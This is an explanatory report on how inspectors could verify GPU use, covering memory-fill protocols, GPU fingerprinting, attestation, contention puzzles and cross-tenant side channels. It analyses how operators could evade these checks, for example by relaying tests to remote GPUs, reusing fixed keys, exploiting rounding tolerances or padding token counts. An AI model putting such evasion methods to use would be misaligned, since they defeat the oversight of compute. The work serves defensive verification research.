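Filling the memory doesn't completely stop a computer from using it, because a program can use the existing contents as working space and restore them before it finishes. Computer scientists call memory used this way catalytic space, after chemical catalysts, which take part in a reaction and come out unchanged.

Suppose a register holds a random number a that the program must preserve. The program can still add x × y to a running total in four steps.

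1. Subtract a × y from the total.
2. Add x to the register, which now holds a + x.
3. Add (a + x) × y to the total.
4. Subtract x from the register, which holds a again.

The total has increased by x × y, and the register is back to its original value. An inspector who only compared the memory before and after would find nothing wrong.

Catalytic methods are unlikely to help a company train a hidden model. If the company adds the model's weights to the inspector's random numbers, it can't read the weights back without knowing those numbers, and it has nowhere to keep a second copy of the numbers. Catalytic methods work for calculations whose steps can each be undone, and they usually take much more time. The company would also fail a challenge that arrived halfway through, unless it could restore the original data before the deadline. In practice, the hidden workload has to fit in the memory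 the inspector leaves unfilled.

### The memory-exhaustion protocol

A memory-exhaustion protocol is meant to show that a machine did nothing substantial for a whole period, not just that its memory was full at one moment. In the simplest theoretical model, the operator has a single computer and no outside help. The verifier fills 99 percent of its memory with random bits at the start and asks for them all back at the end. In between, the computer can do only what fits in the other 1 percent, plus whatever catalytic computation allows by using the filled memory as workspace and then restoring its contents.

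A more practical version avoids sending so much data. The verifier sends a 100-bit seed, which the machine expands into a block D that fills 99 percent of its memory. The function that does this is deliberately slow, so that recomputing even a small part of D takes far longer than answering a challenge. The verifier then sends a stream of new seeds. For each one, the machine uses a fast hash to generate a mask M as long as D and returns the dot product

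M₁D₁ + M₂D₂ + … + MₙDₙ (mod 2)

where Mᵢ and Dᵢ are individual bits. The result is 0 or 1, depending on whether an even or odd number of positions have a 1 in both. The verifier rejects any answer that is wrong or takes more than twice the honest time, and sends challenges so quickly that the machine has no time for anything else.

Every bit of D has a 50% chance of affecting each answer. A cheater who is missing part of D can therefore do little better than guess, and would guess 20 answers in a row correctly about once in a million attempts. A check that samples individual blocks needs hundreds of rounds to detect that a gigabyte is missing.

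The protocol becomes harder to defend once the model includes a GPU, a CPU and a disk with separate memories and links, because the company could keep part of D in host memory or on disk and bring it in during each challenge. An H100 can read its 80 GB in 24 milliseconds, so the time limit would be about 48 milliseconds. A 64 GB/s PCIe link could deliver 3 GB in that time. The mask makes this worse because it takes time to compute. With SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes at a time, an 80 GB mask takes 2.5 billion hashes, or a quarter of a second even at 10 billion hashes per second. The limit then rises to half a second, and the company could keep about 32 GB of D in host memory.

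It could also avoid moving the data. A dot product can be computed in parts, so the CPU could process the piece of D in its own memory and send the GPU a single bit to combine with the rest. Replacing the dot product with a matrix multiplication would favour the GPU, which has circuits built for it. Some recent server CPUs have matrix circuits too, so the GPU's advantage would need measuring. It is still unknown whether any version works on a real H100.

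The protocol may not be needed at all. It keeps the GPU fully occupied, so it can only verify a GPU that is meant to be idle. An inspector can check that more easily by seeing whether the machine draws power or gives off heat, or by having it switched off. An extension would allow one approved computation on scrambled data, but it relies on program obfuscation, a cryptographic technique far too slow for running a language model.

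Two rival governments that want to allow approved chatbots could instead put the GPUs in a neutral country and have technicians from both sides set up each server together. This would be politically awkward but would avoid most of the problems in this section. Memory exhaustion makes more sense where the operator has to keep the hardware and the verifier can't supervise its installation.

### A single wipe or a standing fill

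The inspector can wipe a machine once and then let the company use it, or leave her data in place and keep challenging the machine. A single wipe is useful when she wants to remove data left from earlier work, for example before an approved job starts or after a suspicious one ends. A hidden training run would lose its weights and its optimizer's running averages unless the company had saved them elsewhere.

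Saving the memory's contents before a wipe may be easy. The training state of a 7-billion-weight model is 112 GB, which a 400-gigabit network card can send elsewhere in just over two seconds. A wipe is therefore worth little unless the inspector also controls what enters and leaves the machine, for instance with network taps. It also doesn't show what the machine does a minute later.

The main drawback for an honest company is downtime. A 43-minute wipe once a week takes up 0.4 percent of the machine's time, and a daily one takes up 3 percent. If including the disks adds 24 hours, a weekly wipe takes up over 14 percent, which few companies would accept. The company also has to stop its jobs, reload its models and restore any data it kept on the disks.

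A standing fill suits a GPU that the company has declared idle for weeks or months. It is similar to a proof of space, in which someone shows that they are setting aside storage. *Foundations, Properties, and Security Applications of Puzzles* (2019) describes a version with one setup phase followed by repeated challenges, and an identifier that prevents the same space from counting towards two proofs. The inspector would need that protection if the company had many idle GPUs.

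The verifier might also want to avoid recomputing labels for years. In *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026), the operator commits to the stored data with a tree of hashes and prepares a proof that the data is correct. The verifier can later request random positions under a time limit and check the answers against that commitment. The operator has to do more work at the start, and proofs of this type usually take a lot of computation to produce.

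Because the company knows the seed for generated data, it can delete the labels, use the memory for something else and regenerate the labels later. This matters more for a standing fill than for a single wipe. At Amodo's rates, refilling 130 GiB would take about half an hour on 32 cores, so the challenges have to come often and unpredictably. Streamed random data avoids this problem, unless the company keeps a copy somewhere else.

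Keeping an idle GPU's memory filled costs the company little beyond the power to keep the memory on, since each challenge reads only a few blocks. Continuous computation, like the puzzles that Monfared and colleagues tested, uses much more power, and the memory-exhaustion protocol would keep the GPU at least as busy.

On a working GPU, the inspector can fill only the memory that the declared job doesn't need. A 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits leaves up to 66 GB of an H100 free, but the company needs some of that memory for its users' conversations, and the amount varies. In the earlier Llama 3.3 70B example, a 33 GB fill would displace all 100,000 tokens of conversation. If the inspector leaves enough memory free for the busiest hour of the day, a hidden workload could use that memory at night.

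## Checking that the GPU is whole, genuine and the same one

Filling a GPU's memory proves little if the inspector is wrong about which GPU she is filling. Her program can read the product name, memory size and unique identifier from the driver. But in a virtual machine, the hypervisor controls which device is presented to the driver, and the company controls the hypervisor. The company can present a slice as a whole GPU, or let two virtual machines take turns on one chip so that each seems to have its own. With modified software, it could also move a virtual machine to another chip and keep showing the old identifier.

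The inspector therefore needs evidence that the company can't edit. She can measure behaviour that follows from the chip's design or manufacture, or request a signature from the chip made with a key that the company doesn't have. She may want to check whether the GPU is the claimed model, whether she has access to all of it, or whether it is the same unit she checked last month, and a method that works for one of these checks may not work for the others.

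### Is it the claimed model?

Different GPU models can give slightly different answers to the same sum. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. A GPU splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel. How it splits and adds them depends on the chip and on the kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) that NVIDIA's maths library chooses. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 10,000 products of 0.02 and 0.005 should add up to exactly 1. An A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

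*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan et al., 2024) turns these errors into a fingerprint. Its program passes a fixed input through three layers of a small neural network, then repeats the calculation with several copies of the input in a larger batch. The library may use a different kernel for the larger batch, which changes the last digits of the first copy's result, even though exact arithmetic would give the same answer. The program records these differences and hashes them to form the fingerprint.

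Monfared and colleagues add this fingerprint to their residency check. The GPU computes its fingerprint and uses it as the key for a pseudorandom mask, which it applies to every block of the challenge data:

masked block = block ⊕ mask

The ⊕ operation flips each bit of the block where the mask has a 1. An A100 used in place of an H100 would compute a different key, so its masked data and final digest would be wrong. Another H100 with the same software runs the same kernels and rounds in the same way, so it passes wherever it is. Monfared and colleagues say the fingerprint is not a secure binding, and they report no error rates for it.

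A more avoidable weakness is that the input is fixed, so the key never changes. The company could compute the key once on a real H100 and copy it to any other machine. The inspector could prevent this by sending a new input each time, but she would need her own H100, running the same software, to compute the correct key.

The fingerprint is also not quite unique to a GPU model. In tests by Clifford and colleagues, the A40, a datacentre card, had the same fingerprint as the RTX 3090 Ti, a gaming card. With an older version of PyTorch, the machine-learning library, the RTX 4000 Ada matched the RTX A4000 from the previous generation, but a newer version separated them. An RTX A6000 produced three different fingerprints across seven combinations of software versions. The inspector therefore has to fix the software version and test the models that the company might swap. The tests included an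 H100 but no H200. The two share a processor design, so rounding may not distinguish them, but their memory sizes do.

She may not need to install anything to identify the GPU model. Wimbauer and colleagues identified it using only a language model's text answers. They ran three small language models on 30 combinations of serving software and GPU type (H100, A100 or L4). When the language model always chose its most probable next token, their classifier identified the GPU type every time, and about 100 well-chosen prompts were enough. With random sampling, average accuracy was between 58 and 78 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

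The company might struggle to tell these prompts from ordinary traffic. But the classifier's training data included all 30 setups, and the researchers kept each prompt's position in the batch fixed, whereas it would vary on a busy chatbot. The inspector would also have to reproduce the company's software on every GPU model she suspected.

The layout of the memory system provides evidence that doesn't depend on rounding. Alpay and Alpay fill most of the GPU's memory, choose 64 locations spread across it, and time reads from every multiprocessor to every location, bypassing the caches. The resulting table of delays is called a latency map. A B200 consists of two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package, and its map divides the multiprocessors into two groups of 74. Reads within a die took 278 clock cycles, and reads across dies took 308. The H200's map also had two groups, with 66 multiprocessors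 each, and reads across groups took 31 cycles longer than reads within them.

The test identifies a GPU's broad class better than its exact model. Earlier researchers found a similar division in the H100. The H100 has the same number of multiprocessors as the H200, so the inspector would again need to check the memory size to tell the two apart.

### Is it all of the GPU?

Filling the memory and timing a large computation are the simplest ways to expose a partition. Measuring peak memory bandwidth can also expose one. Alpay and Alpay measured it by adding parallel reads until the total rate stopped rising, at 881 GB/s on a V100, 1,637 GB/s on an RTX PRO 6000 and 6,986 GB/s on a B200. Half a B200 should level off at roughly half the full card's rate. A low result means that some capacity is missing, but a busy neighbour could cause the same shortfall as a partition.

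A latency map should also change when an operator partitions the GPU with MIG. A map measured from inside one instance should have fewer rows and cover fewer memory regions. If the instance's multiprocessors and memory were all on one die of a B200, the map might no longer divide into two groups.

The map of a time-sliced vGPU would probably keep the normal shape, with occasional very long readings when another vGPU's time slice interrupted a measurement. An inspector who discarded those readings as noise would lose the evidence that the GPU is shared.

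These are predictions, because nobody appears to have published a latency map from inside a MIG instance or a vGPU. Alpay and Alpay tested neither, and they excluded contention between customers from their study. The experiment would be quick for anyone who could partition a B200, since one snapshot of the whole GPU takes about 2.5 seconds.

Latency maps might also reveal when the company presents one chip as two GPUs. Two virtual machines taking turns on the same chip should produce nearly identical maps, so the inspector could look for duplicates among the maps of all the declared GPUs. This works only if different chips of the same model produce noticeably different maps.

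### Is it the same unit as before?

Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same design. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) describes how to use them to recognise individual computers through a web browser, by timing the separate execution units in each GPU. Measurement noise and other programs change the timings from run to run, so a match is probabilistic.

A latency map can identify a chip only if it stays the same on that chip and differs on others. The 0.09-cycle variation in Alpay and Alpay's six-hour run on a busy RTX 5090 is good evidence of stability. They took a map about once a minute, and each correlated with the first at 0.9997 or higher.

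Their evidence that chips differ is much weaker. They told apart an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which have 170 and 188 multiprocessors, so counting multiprocessors would have been enough. The two earlier papers they cite for differences between chips of the same model provide little support, because they are mainly about programs that spy on each other through shared hardware.

*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) reports how long each multiprocessor took to reach the shared cache on two L40s. The averages were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the differences between corresponding multiprocessors had a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles. Repeated readings typically varied by only 0.006 cycles. A classifier told the two GPUs apart every time.

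Two GPUs are too few to show how often two units among thousands would look alike. Alpay and Başaran suggest that part of the difference comes from which multiprocessors NVIDIA has switched off, since an L40 uses 142 of the 144 on its chip. If NVIDIA switches them off in fixed neighbouring pairs, there are only 72 possible patterns, which thousands of L40s would have to share. Smaller manufacturing differences would then have to distinguish units with the same pattern. An H100 has more multiprocessors switched off, so it has more possible patterns.

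The inspector also has to account for how busy the GPU is. Over an hour at full load, the average delay for each multiprocessor barely changed. But the accuracy of a classifier that recognised individual multiprocessors from finer details fell from 99 percent on an idle L40 to 8.5 percent on a busy one. Training it on readings from a busy GPU raised the second figure to 91.4 percent. The inspector should therefore compare average delays, or record each GPU both idle and busy.

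Tee and Happel (2026) ran a larger test, with 24 H200s, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their program makes a GPU's multiprocessors race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. Matching a new run to the most similar stored run identified the correct GPU 98.8 percent of the time. Using the better match from two new runs raised this to 100 percent.

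However, every GPU in the test was already on file. An inspector also has to recognise a GPU that is not on file, so she needs a limit on how much two runs on the same GPU may differ. Tee and Happel found that such runs occasionally differ a lot, which makes this limit hard to set. They also have not established whether the fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes or years of use.

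If the fingerprint is fixed, the company can record it once, move the GPU and send the recording. Tee and Happel prevent this by adding a random seed, which determines which threads race and how long each one waits. Each seed produces a different result, so the inspector has to record the results for many secret seeds while she still trusts whoever holds the GPU. Each run takes 2.9 seconds and their test recorded eight runs per seed, so 1,000 seeds would take about six and a half hours per GPU. If each seed is used once, they would last almost three years at one check a day, but less than 17 hours at one a minute. Alpay and Alpay describe no comparable challenge for their latency map.

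### Certificates and location

A series of latency maps contains a lot of raw data. Alpay and Alpay reduce it to a summary S of counts, averages, variances and extremes, then combine several SHA-256 hashes into a topology certificate:

C = H(source code) ‖ H(settings) ‖ H(S) ‖ H(raw data) ‖ M

Here H is the hash, ‖ joins the pieces together, and M contains the device details and the rule for judging the result. A verifier without a GPU can check the summary against its hash and apply the rule.

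The hashes reveal changes made after the certificate was issued, but they don't prove that the measurements came from a GPU. A customer who runs the program herself has some reason to trust the result, although a provider who controls the host could still alter it. If the company runs the program and sends the inspector only the certificate, it could invent a map and hash it.

The certificate can also include evidence about the machine's location. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a machine that replies within ρ seconds can be no farther away than

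r = ½ × ρ × 200,000 km

The nearest measurement point to the rented B200 received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 km of that point. Alpay and Alpay combined such limits from many points to get their 44 km estimate. For a V100 with fewer measurement points nearby, the estimate was 270 km. In an earlier test, they timed messages from a machine said to be in Sofia to servers at known locations. The timings ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

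They argue that the GPU's fingerprint prevents the company from relaying the test to a GPU elsewhere. But the timed replies for the B200 came from a network port on the host, not from the GPU. Putting the timings and the latency map in the same certificate doesn't show that both came from the same place. The company could leave a small server in the approved building to answer the timing messages and get the map from a GPU abroad.

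Tee and Happel propose timing the fingerprint calculation itself, which would connect the reply to the GPU. But they recognise that the company might speed up the calculation. Making a 2.9-second run 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of about 2,900 km. A useful location check would need a much shorter calculation, or one that the company could not speed up.

### NVIDIA's attestation

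Some NVIDIA datacentre GPUs can prove their identity with a signature when they run in confidential-computing mode. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how this works on an H100. NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive another key, which it uses to sign reports. The verifier then makes four checks.

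1. She collects five certificates that link the signing key to the GPU's identity and then to NVIDIA's root certificate. She uses her own trusted copy of the root.
2. She checks the signatures and asks NVIDIA's online service whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
3. She requests a report that includes a fresh random number and checks its signature.
4. She compares the report's 64 measurement records, which contain hashes of components such as firmware and settings, with reference values from NVIDIA.

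A pass is stronger evidence of the GPU's model and identity than any result from the timing tests. Intel's documentation for its Trust Authority service (Intel, 2026) includes a sample result, which lists the chip model, a unique device number, and the driver and firmware versions. It also shows that secure boot was on and debugging was off.

The sample has no field for memory in use, processor utilization or running programs, so a company could pass attestation every hour while running an undeclared model. It also has no field showing whether an administrator has partitioned the GPU, though one of the measured settings might cover this.

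Confidential-computing mode also hides information that an honest host could otherwise give the inspector. Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers from the host. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential-computing mode, only 0.02 percent did. This helps protect a customer's data from the server's owner but leaves fewer readings for an outside observer.

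Software in the protected virtual machine can supply some of the missing information. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines the GPU's attestation with signed evidence from an Intel processor. It also records which operation ran and hashes of its inputs and outputs, adding less than 11 percent overhead for common operations. This could confirm that a declared training job ran as reported, but it would not show that the GPU did nothing else before or after the job.

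Attestation also depends on NVIDIA at every stage, because NVIDIA issues the keys, provides the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke. Intel offers a local checker that can verify a report without sending it to NVIDIA's attestation service, but the checker still gets its reference values and revocation information from NVIDIA. Most cloud customers can probably accept this. A government that suspects NVIDIA of working with a rival has more reason to object, because anyone who controlled the signing keys could give a fake device a valid identity. People with physical access to trusted hardware may also be able to extract its secrets or tamper with it.

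### Choosing a method

| Method | Claimed model? | Whole GPU? | Same unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point fingerprint | Usually, if the software is fixed | No | No |
| Latency map | Broad class | Untested | Worked on two L40s |
| Seeded counter race | Untested | Untested | Worked on 24 H200s |
| Memory and bandwidth tests | Partly | Yes, unless a neighbour disturbs them | No |
| NVIDIA attestation | Yes | Not in the sample result | Yes |

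If the GPU supports attestation and both sides trust NVIDIA's keys, the inspector should use it to identify the GPU. She should then fill the memory and measure the bandwidth to find out whether she has the whole GPU.

Customers who rent a consumer card such as the RTX 5090 cannot use NVIDIA's attestation. A latency map is the better choice for them, provided they record one on the first day and repeat the measurement later. The map is more useful for catching a reseller who quietly swaps cards than one who alters the measurements.

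If the inspector doesn't need to identify a particular H100, a floating-point fingerprint is enough, as long as they vary the input and challenge all the declared GPUs at once.

The seeded race is more promising for two governments that don't trust the same vendor but can test the GPUs together before delivery. They would first need to test the race on many more GPUs and have independent experts try to fake the answers.

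## Detecting other workloads on the same GPU

After the inspector confirms that the company's H100 is genuine and whole, a small hidden model may still be running in the 20 GB of memory that her challenge data doesn't occupy. To check, she can run a contention probe, which is a task whose normal duration she knows. The probe should take longer if a hidden model is using the processor.

### How one workload slows another

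Time-slicing gives each workload an equal turn on the GPU, so a probe runs at full speed when alone and at about half speed when it shares the GPU with a busy chatbot. If a hidden model were also always busy, the probe would run at a third of full speed.

Programs that run at the same time compete in less regular ways. *Mosaic* (2026) lists five sources of interference inside a multiprocessor: the arithmetic pipelines, the scheduler that issues instructions, a small memory that threads share, the units that handle reads and writes, and the caches. Contention is strongest when both programs rely on the same pipeline, and it affects a program more when few of its threads are ready to run. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) adds that a program that issues instructions very quickly can monopolise the scheduler and significantly slow the other programs.

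Running the programs on separate multiprocessors removes most of these conflicts, but the programs still share the larger cache and the channels to GPU memory. *PairSight* (2026) measured the remaining interference by running pairs of operators (single steps of a neural network) together. Operators that mostly do arithmetic hardly slowed, whatever ran beside them. Operators that mostly access memory often slowed markedly, and the slowdown for a single operator ranged from negligible to more than twofold depending on what it was paired with. A probe that only does arithmetic could therefore miss a hidden model running on other multiprocessors. A model in another MIG instance might not slow any probe, because MIG also separates the memory channels.

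### Three puzzles

Monfared and colleagues built three probes that load different parts of the GPU. Each is a puzzle that takes a lot of work to solve but little to check.

In the hash search, the inspector sends a fresh random number, called a salt, and the GPU tries one input x after another until it finds one for which

H(salt ‖ x) < target

A lower target requires more attempts on average. The inspector checks the answer by computing a single hash. The hash is Argon2id with 1 MB of working memory per thread, so the search puts load on both GPU memory and the CUDA cores, the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units.

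The repeated-squaring puzzle is a verifiable delay function, a computation that has to run in sequence but has a short proof of correctness. The GPU starts with a number g and squares it T times, keeping only the remainder after division by N:

y = g^(2^T) mod N

N is the product of two secret primes. Without them there is no known shortcut, and each squaring needs the previous result, so extra threads cannot speed up a chain. The GPU runs many chains side by side to keep its CUDA cores busy. For each, it also returns a proof π. Both sides derive a prime q by hashing the puzzle's details, and r is the remainder when 2^T is divided by q. The inspector then checks that

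π^q × g^r = y (mod N)

This takes very little work even when T is in the millions. An inspector who chooses N herself could skip the proof, because knowing N's prime factors lets her calculate y directly. The company must not learn these factors, or it could also calculate y directly.

For the matrix puzzle, the GPU derives two large matrices A and B from a seed, multiplies them to get C, and hashes the result. If the hash isn't small enough, it derives another pair and tries again. This loads the tensor cores, circuits built for matrix multiplication that do most of the arithmetic in language models. The inspector checks C with Freivalds' algorithm. She picks a random vector v of zeros and ones and tests whether

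A(Bv) = Cv

A wrong C passes each round with probability at most one half. Monfared and colleagues ran five rounds, so a wrong C has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing them all. For the 32,768 × 32,768 matrices in their H100 experiment, five rounds need about 2,200 times fewer multiplications than recomputing C.

The matrix puzzle's size causes practical problems. C has over a billion entries, so at 32 bits each the company has to send the inspector 4.3 GB for every solution. With A and B at 16 bits per entry, the puzzle occupies 8.6 GB of GPU memory, and running it alongside the 60 GB residency check would leave the approved model about 11 GB.

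Rounding causes a more serious difficulty. Two correct calculations can differ in their last digits, so the inspector has to tolerate small errors. The company could apparently exploit this by computing one product, then changing the last digits of one entry repeatedly until the hash was small enough. The altered C would pass as ordinary rounding, and the company would have skipped all the other multiplications. Monfared and colleagues suggest exact arithmetic modulo a prime so that rounding does not cause honest answers to fail. Exact arithmetic would also expose such alterations, but a C with a single wrong entry would still pass five rounds about one time in 32, so the inspector would want more rounds.

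### The runs beside language models

Monfared and colleagues tested the hash search and the squaring puzzle on a T4, an older and much smaller datacentre GPU with 16 GB of memory. They timed 300 hash solutions with no language model running, 300 with TinyLlama running (about 2 GB), and 300 with Qwen2.5-7B running (about 9 GB). TinyLlama caused a moderate delay and Qwen a larger one.

The squaring puzzle tests added a version of Llama 2 that took about 12 GB. Each chain had about a million squarings, and the GPU ran 128 or 256 chains at once (the paper gives both numbers). The delays depended partly on whether a model used CUDA cores or tensor cores, so memory size alone did not determine them. Without a language model running, the times were much more consistent than in the hash search and grew almost in proportion to the number of squarings.

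The researchers ran the matrix puzzle on an H100, where larger models again caused longer delays. These runs are good evidence that an active language model slows all three puzzles. However, they compare a GPU running one model with a GPU running none, whereas the inspector has to distinguish an approved chatbot running alone from the same chatbot running alongside a hidden workload. The researchers also did not run all three puzzles on the same GPU, so it is unclear how well the puzzles together would identify the hidden workload.

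The table gives their assessment of the costs, with the residency check for comparison.

| Probe | Main load | Power cost | Time to detect a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | CUDA cores and GPU memory | High and continuous | Long, because it needs many solutions |
| Squaring | CUDA cores | Moderate and continuous | Medium, because run times are predictable |
| Matrix multiplication | Tensor cores | High and continuous | Long, because it needs many solutions |
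| Residency check | GPU memory | Negligible | One challenge |

In ten-minute runs, the continuous puzzles also noticeably reduced the number of tokens per second that users of the language model would get. Sending puzzles only occasionally, at random times, would reduce this slowdown, but the company could pause a hidden computation when a puzzle arrives and resume it afterwards. The hidden job would then lose little more than the time the puzzle takes. Occasional puzzles do work for a residency check, because the company needs time to put the missing data back.

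The company could also use other GPUs, dividing the hash search, the squaring chains or the attempts at a matrix puzzle among several machines. Monfared and colleagues argue that the puzzles are hard to outsource. That is plausible if the work goes to ordinary processors, which are much slower at it, but less convincing if it goes to a spare H100 in the next rack. As with the residency check, a correct answer on time does not show which GPU did the work.

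### Deciding whether the GPU is too slow

In both the hash search and the matrix puzzle, every attempt has the same small chance of success, so solve times follow an exponential distribution. A GPU that takes 10 seconds on average will take more than 20 seconds about one time in seven, and more than 30 seconds one time in 20, so a single slow answer is very weak evidence that the GPU is running another workload.

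The inspector can instead add up the times for n solutions. She first chooses the lowest solving rate she will accept, λ_min, for which the expected time per solution is 1/λ_min. If S is the total time, Monfared and colleagues accept the GPU when

S ≤ χ² / (2λ_min)

Here χ² comes from a standard table of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. For 20 solutions and a 5 percent chance of rejecting a GPU exactly at the minimum rate, the value is 55.76. Half of that is 27.9, so the total time may be at most 27.9 times the expected time per solution. If that expected time is 10 seconds, 20 solutions should take 200 seconds on average, and the limit is 279 seconds. The researchers also add an allowance for network delay, which would be two seconds at 0.1 seconds per solution.

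A GPU running at half the minimum rate takes 400 seconds on average. It still finishes within 279 seconds about 7 percent of the time, so the test detects it about 93 percent of the time.

The same paper gives a simpler rule, which accepts the GPU if its average solve time is no longer than 1/λ_min. For 20 solutions, this lowers the limit from 279 seconds to 200. The next table compares the two rules.

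| Actual rate, compared with the minimum | Rejected by the chi-square test | Rejected by the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 140% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 100% | 5% | 47% |
| 80% | 28% | 81% |
| 50% | 93% | 99.7% |

An operator exactly at the minimum therefore fails the simpler rule nearly half the time. Collecting more solutions does not help, because the average time is about equally likely to be above or below the expected time. The rule is usable only if honest GPUs run well above the minimum. With 20 solutions, they need to be about 40 percent faster than the minimum to keep false alarms at 5 percent.

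Smaller slowdowns take much longer to detect. If a hidden model cuts the probe's share of the GPU from a half to a third, the solving rate falls by a third, and a test using 20 solutions detects this only about 60 percent of the time. Detecting it 95 percent of the time takes about 66 solutions. Detecting a 20 percent slowdown equally reliably takes about 220.

These numbers may make the matrix puzzle impractical at the researchers' settings. Their difficulty of 10 appears to mean an average of 1,024 multiplications per solution, which would take an H100 over a minute at its peak rate. Twenty solutions would take about 24 minutes, and 220 would take over four hours. The inspector could set an easier puzzle, but the company would then have to send a 4.3 GB matrix more often.

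A 5 percent false-alarm rate is also too high for checking thousands of GPUs. Allowing only one false alarm in a million raises the time limit for 20 solutions to about 49 times the expected time for one solution, and the test then catches a half-speed GPU only 16 percent of the time. Requiring 80 solutions raises that to more than 95 percent.

The squaring puzzle avoids most of this waiting. If honest runs vary by only 1 percent, a 10 percent slowdown stands out in a single run. The puzzle is probably the best of the three for a quick test, as long as the hidden workload uses the CUDA cores enough to disturb it.

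### What a slowdown cannot tell

An inspector cannot tell from a late answer alone what delayed it. Suppose the inspector's squaring puzzle takes 30 percent longer at noon than at midnight. The company may be running a hidden model, or the approved chatbot may have more users at lunchtime. The GPU may have overheated and lowered its clock speed (throttling), or the network may have been congested. Monfared and colleagues mention the heat from continuous puzzles as a drawback, but they report no test of throttling.

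Network delay is the easiest cause of a slow response to separate from the others. The inspector can send one puzzle with a million squarings and another with two million. A steady network delay adds the same amount of time to both, so the difference between the two times depends only on the GPU. Another workload on the GPU or a lower clock speed would increase that difference.

For the other causes, she needs a baseline of how long the probe takes when the GPU is running only the approved chatbot. She should measure it at several levels of traffic and, as with the time limit for a residency check, on her own H100.

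Combining several probes would narrow the possibilities further. Lowering the processor's clock speed should slow all arithmetic by about the same percentage. A language model should slow some puzzles more than others, depending on how much it uses the tensor cores, CUDA cores and memory. The following patterns are predictions from how the hardware works, not measurements.

| Cause | Pattern to expect |
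|---|---|
| Hidden workload | Uneven delays across the puzzles that don't follow the chatbot's traffic |
| Busy declared job | Uneven delays that rise and fall with the chatbot's traffic |
| Throttling | Similar percentage delays in arithmetic-heavy puzzles, often building up over minutes |
| Network delay | The same number of milliseconds added to short and long puzzles |

The hardest workload to detect is a hidden chatbot running beside an approved one, because both use the GPU in much the same way. The inspector has to compare the delays with the number of tokens the approved chatbot produced. If the company reports that number, it can add the hidden chatbot's tokens to the total and make the delays look normal.

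Another tenant can also slow the probe on purpose. *Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that slowed other applications on the same GPU by an average factor of 4.8 after triggering a protective feature of the memory chips. The size of a slowdown is therefore poor evidence of how much computation the other tenant did, and a malicious customer could make an honest cloud company fail the inspector's test.

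### Leaks between tenants

Tenants on a shared GPU can also use slowdowns to spy on one another. Refresh management, the protective feature that Nazaraliyev and colleagues triggered, guards against bit flips. GPU memory consists of many banks, and the feature counts how often programs open rows of cells in each one. When the count gets too high, the chip refreshes rows at risk or briefly blocks the bank. Programs can have data in the same bank, so one can notice delays that another causes.

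Nazaraliyev and colleagues found this leak on three consumer cards, the GeForce RTX 3070 Ti, 3080 and 4060, and on the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and similar devices. On the cards, they identified which application a neighbour was running with an F1 score of up to 95 percent. The F1 score accounts for both wrong and missed identifications. Two cooperating programs could also send each other over 50 kilobytes per second through a single memory bank, with an error rate of 0.03 percent. The standard for HBM3, the H100's memory type, includes the same feature, but the researchers did not test a GPU with HBM.

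Virtual machines on time-sliced virtual GPUs (vGPUs) take turns, so they do not compete directly, but they still leak information through shared translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), small caches that record where each program's data sits in physical memory. When one virtual machine's turn ends, traces of its activity stay in the TLBs, and the next virtual machine can detect them by timing its own memory accesses.

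In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (February 2026), Jin, Guo and Zhang demonstrated this on an A10, a datacentre GPU that cloud companies often divide into vGPUs. From one virtual machine, they identified with 91 percent accuracy which of 100 websites a user was opening in another. They trained their classifier on a separate virtual machine, so they did not need earlier recordings of the victim. Traces from Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Cloud contained little background noise, which suggests that the method could work in real clouds, though they did not spy on other customers there.

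NVIDIA reviewed the findings, decided that the leak was not a bug, and said newer GPU designs would isolate these caches better. On existing GPUs, the vGPU software could clear the caches at the end of every turn, but Jin and colleagues expect this to slow every tenant. A tenant can also add random memory accesses to hide its activity. MIG may not avoid the problem entirely, since a 2023 study that Jin and colleagues build on used the same kind of cache to challenge MIG's isolation.

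The inspector might be able to use this leak. Jin and colleagues suggest that a tenant could watch for unusually frequent misses in the shared cache as a sign of spying. A similar measurement might reveal a hidden vGPU, because the neighbour's traces remain after its turn ends. The inspector would first have to measure how many misses the approved workload causes, and she would need software on the GPU that the company could not alter.

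### Flipped bits

Memory faults threaten isolation more directly, because they may let one tenant change another's data. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory cells so often that electrical disturbance flips bits in nearby rows, even if the program has no permission to access the data there.

*GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first such flips on NVIDIA GPUs. It found eight on an RTX A6000 workstation card and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. *GPUBreach* (2026) then used flips on an A6000 to corrupt page tables, the records that determine which memory each program may access. Other researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory in 2026 and found most of them vulnerable, according to Tom's Hardware. The newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 cards in those tests resisted the attacks.

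In July 2025, NVIDIA advised enabling error-correcting code (ECC), according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. This was enough to protect against the attacks known at the time.

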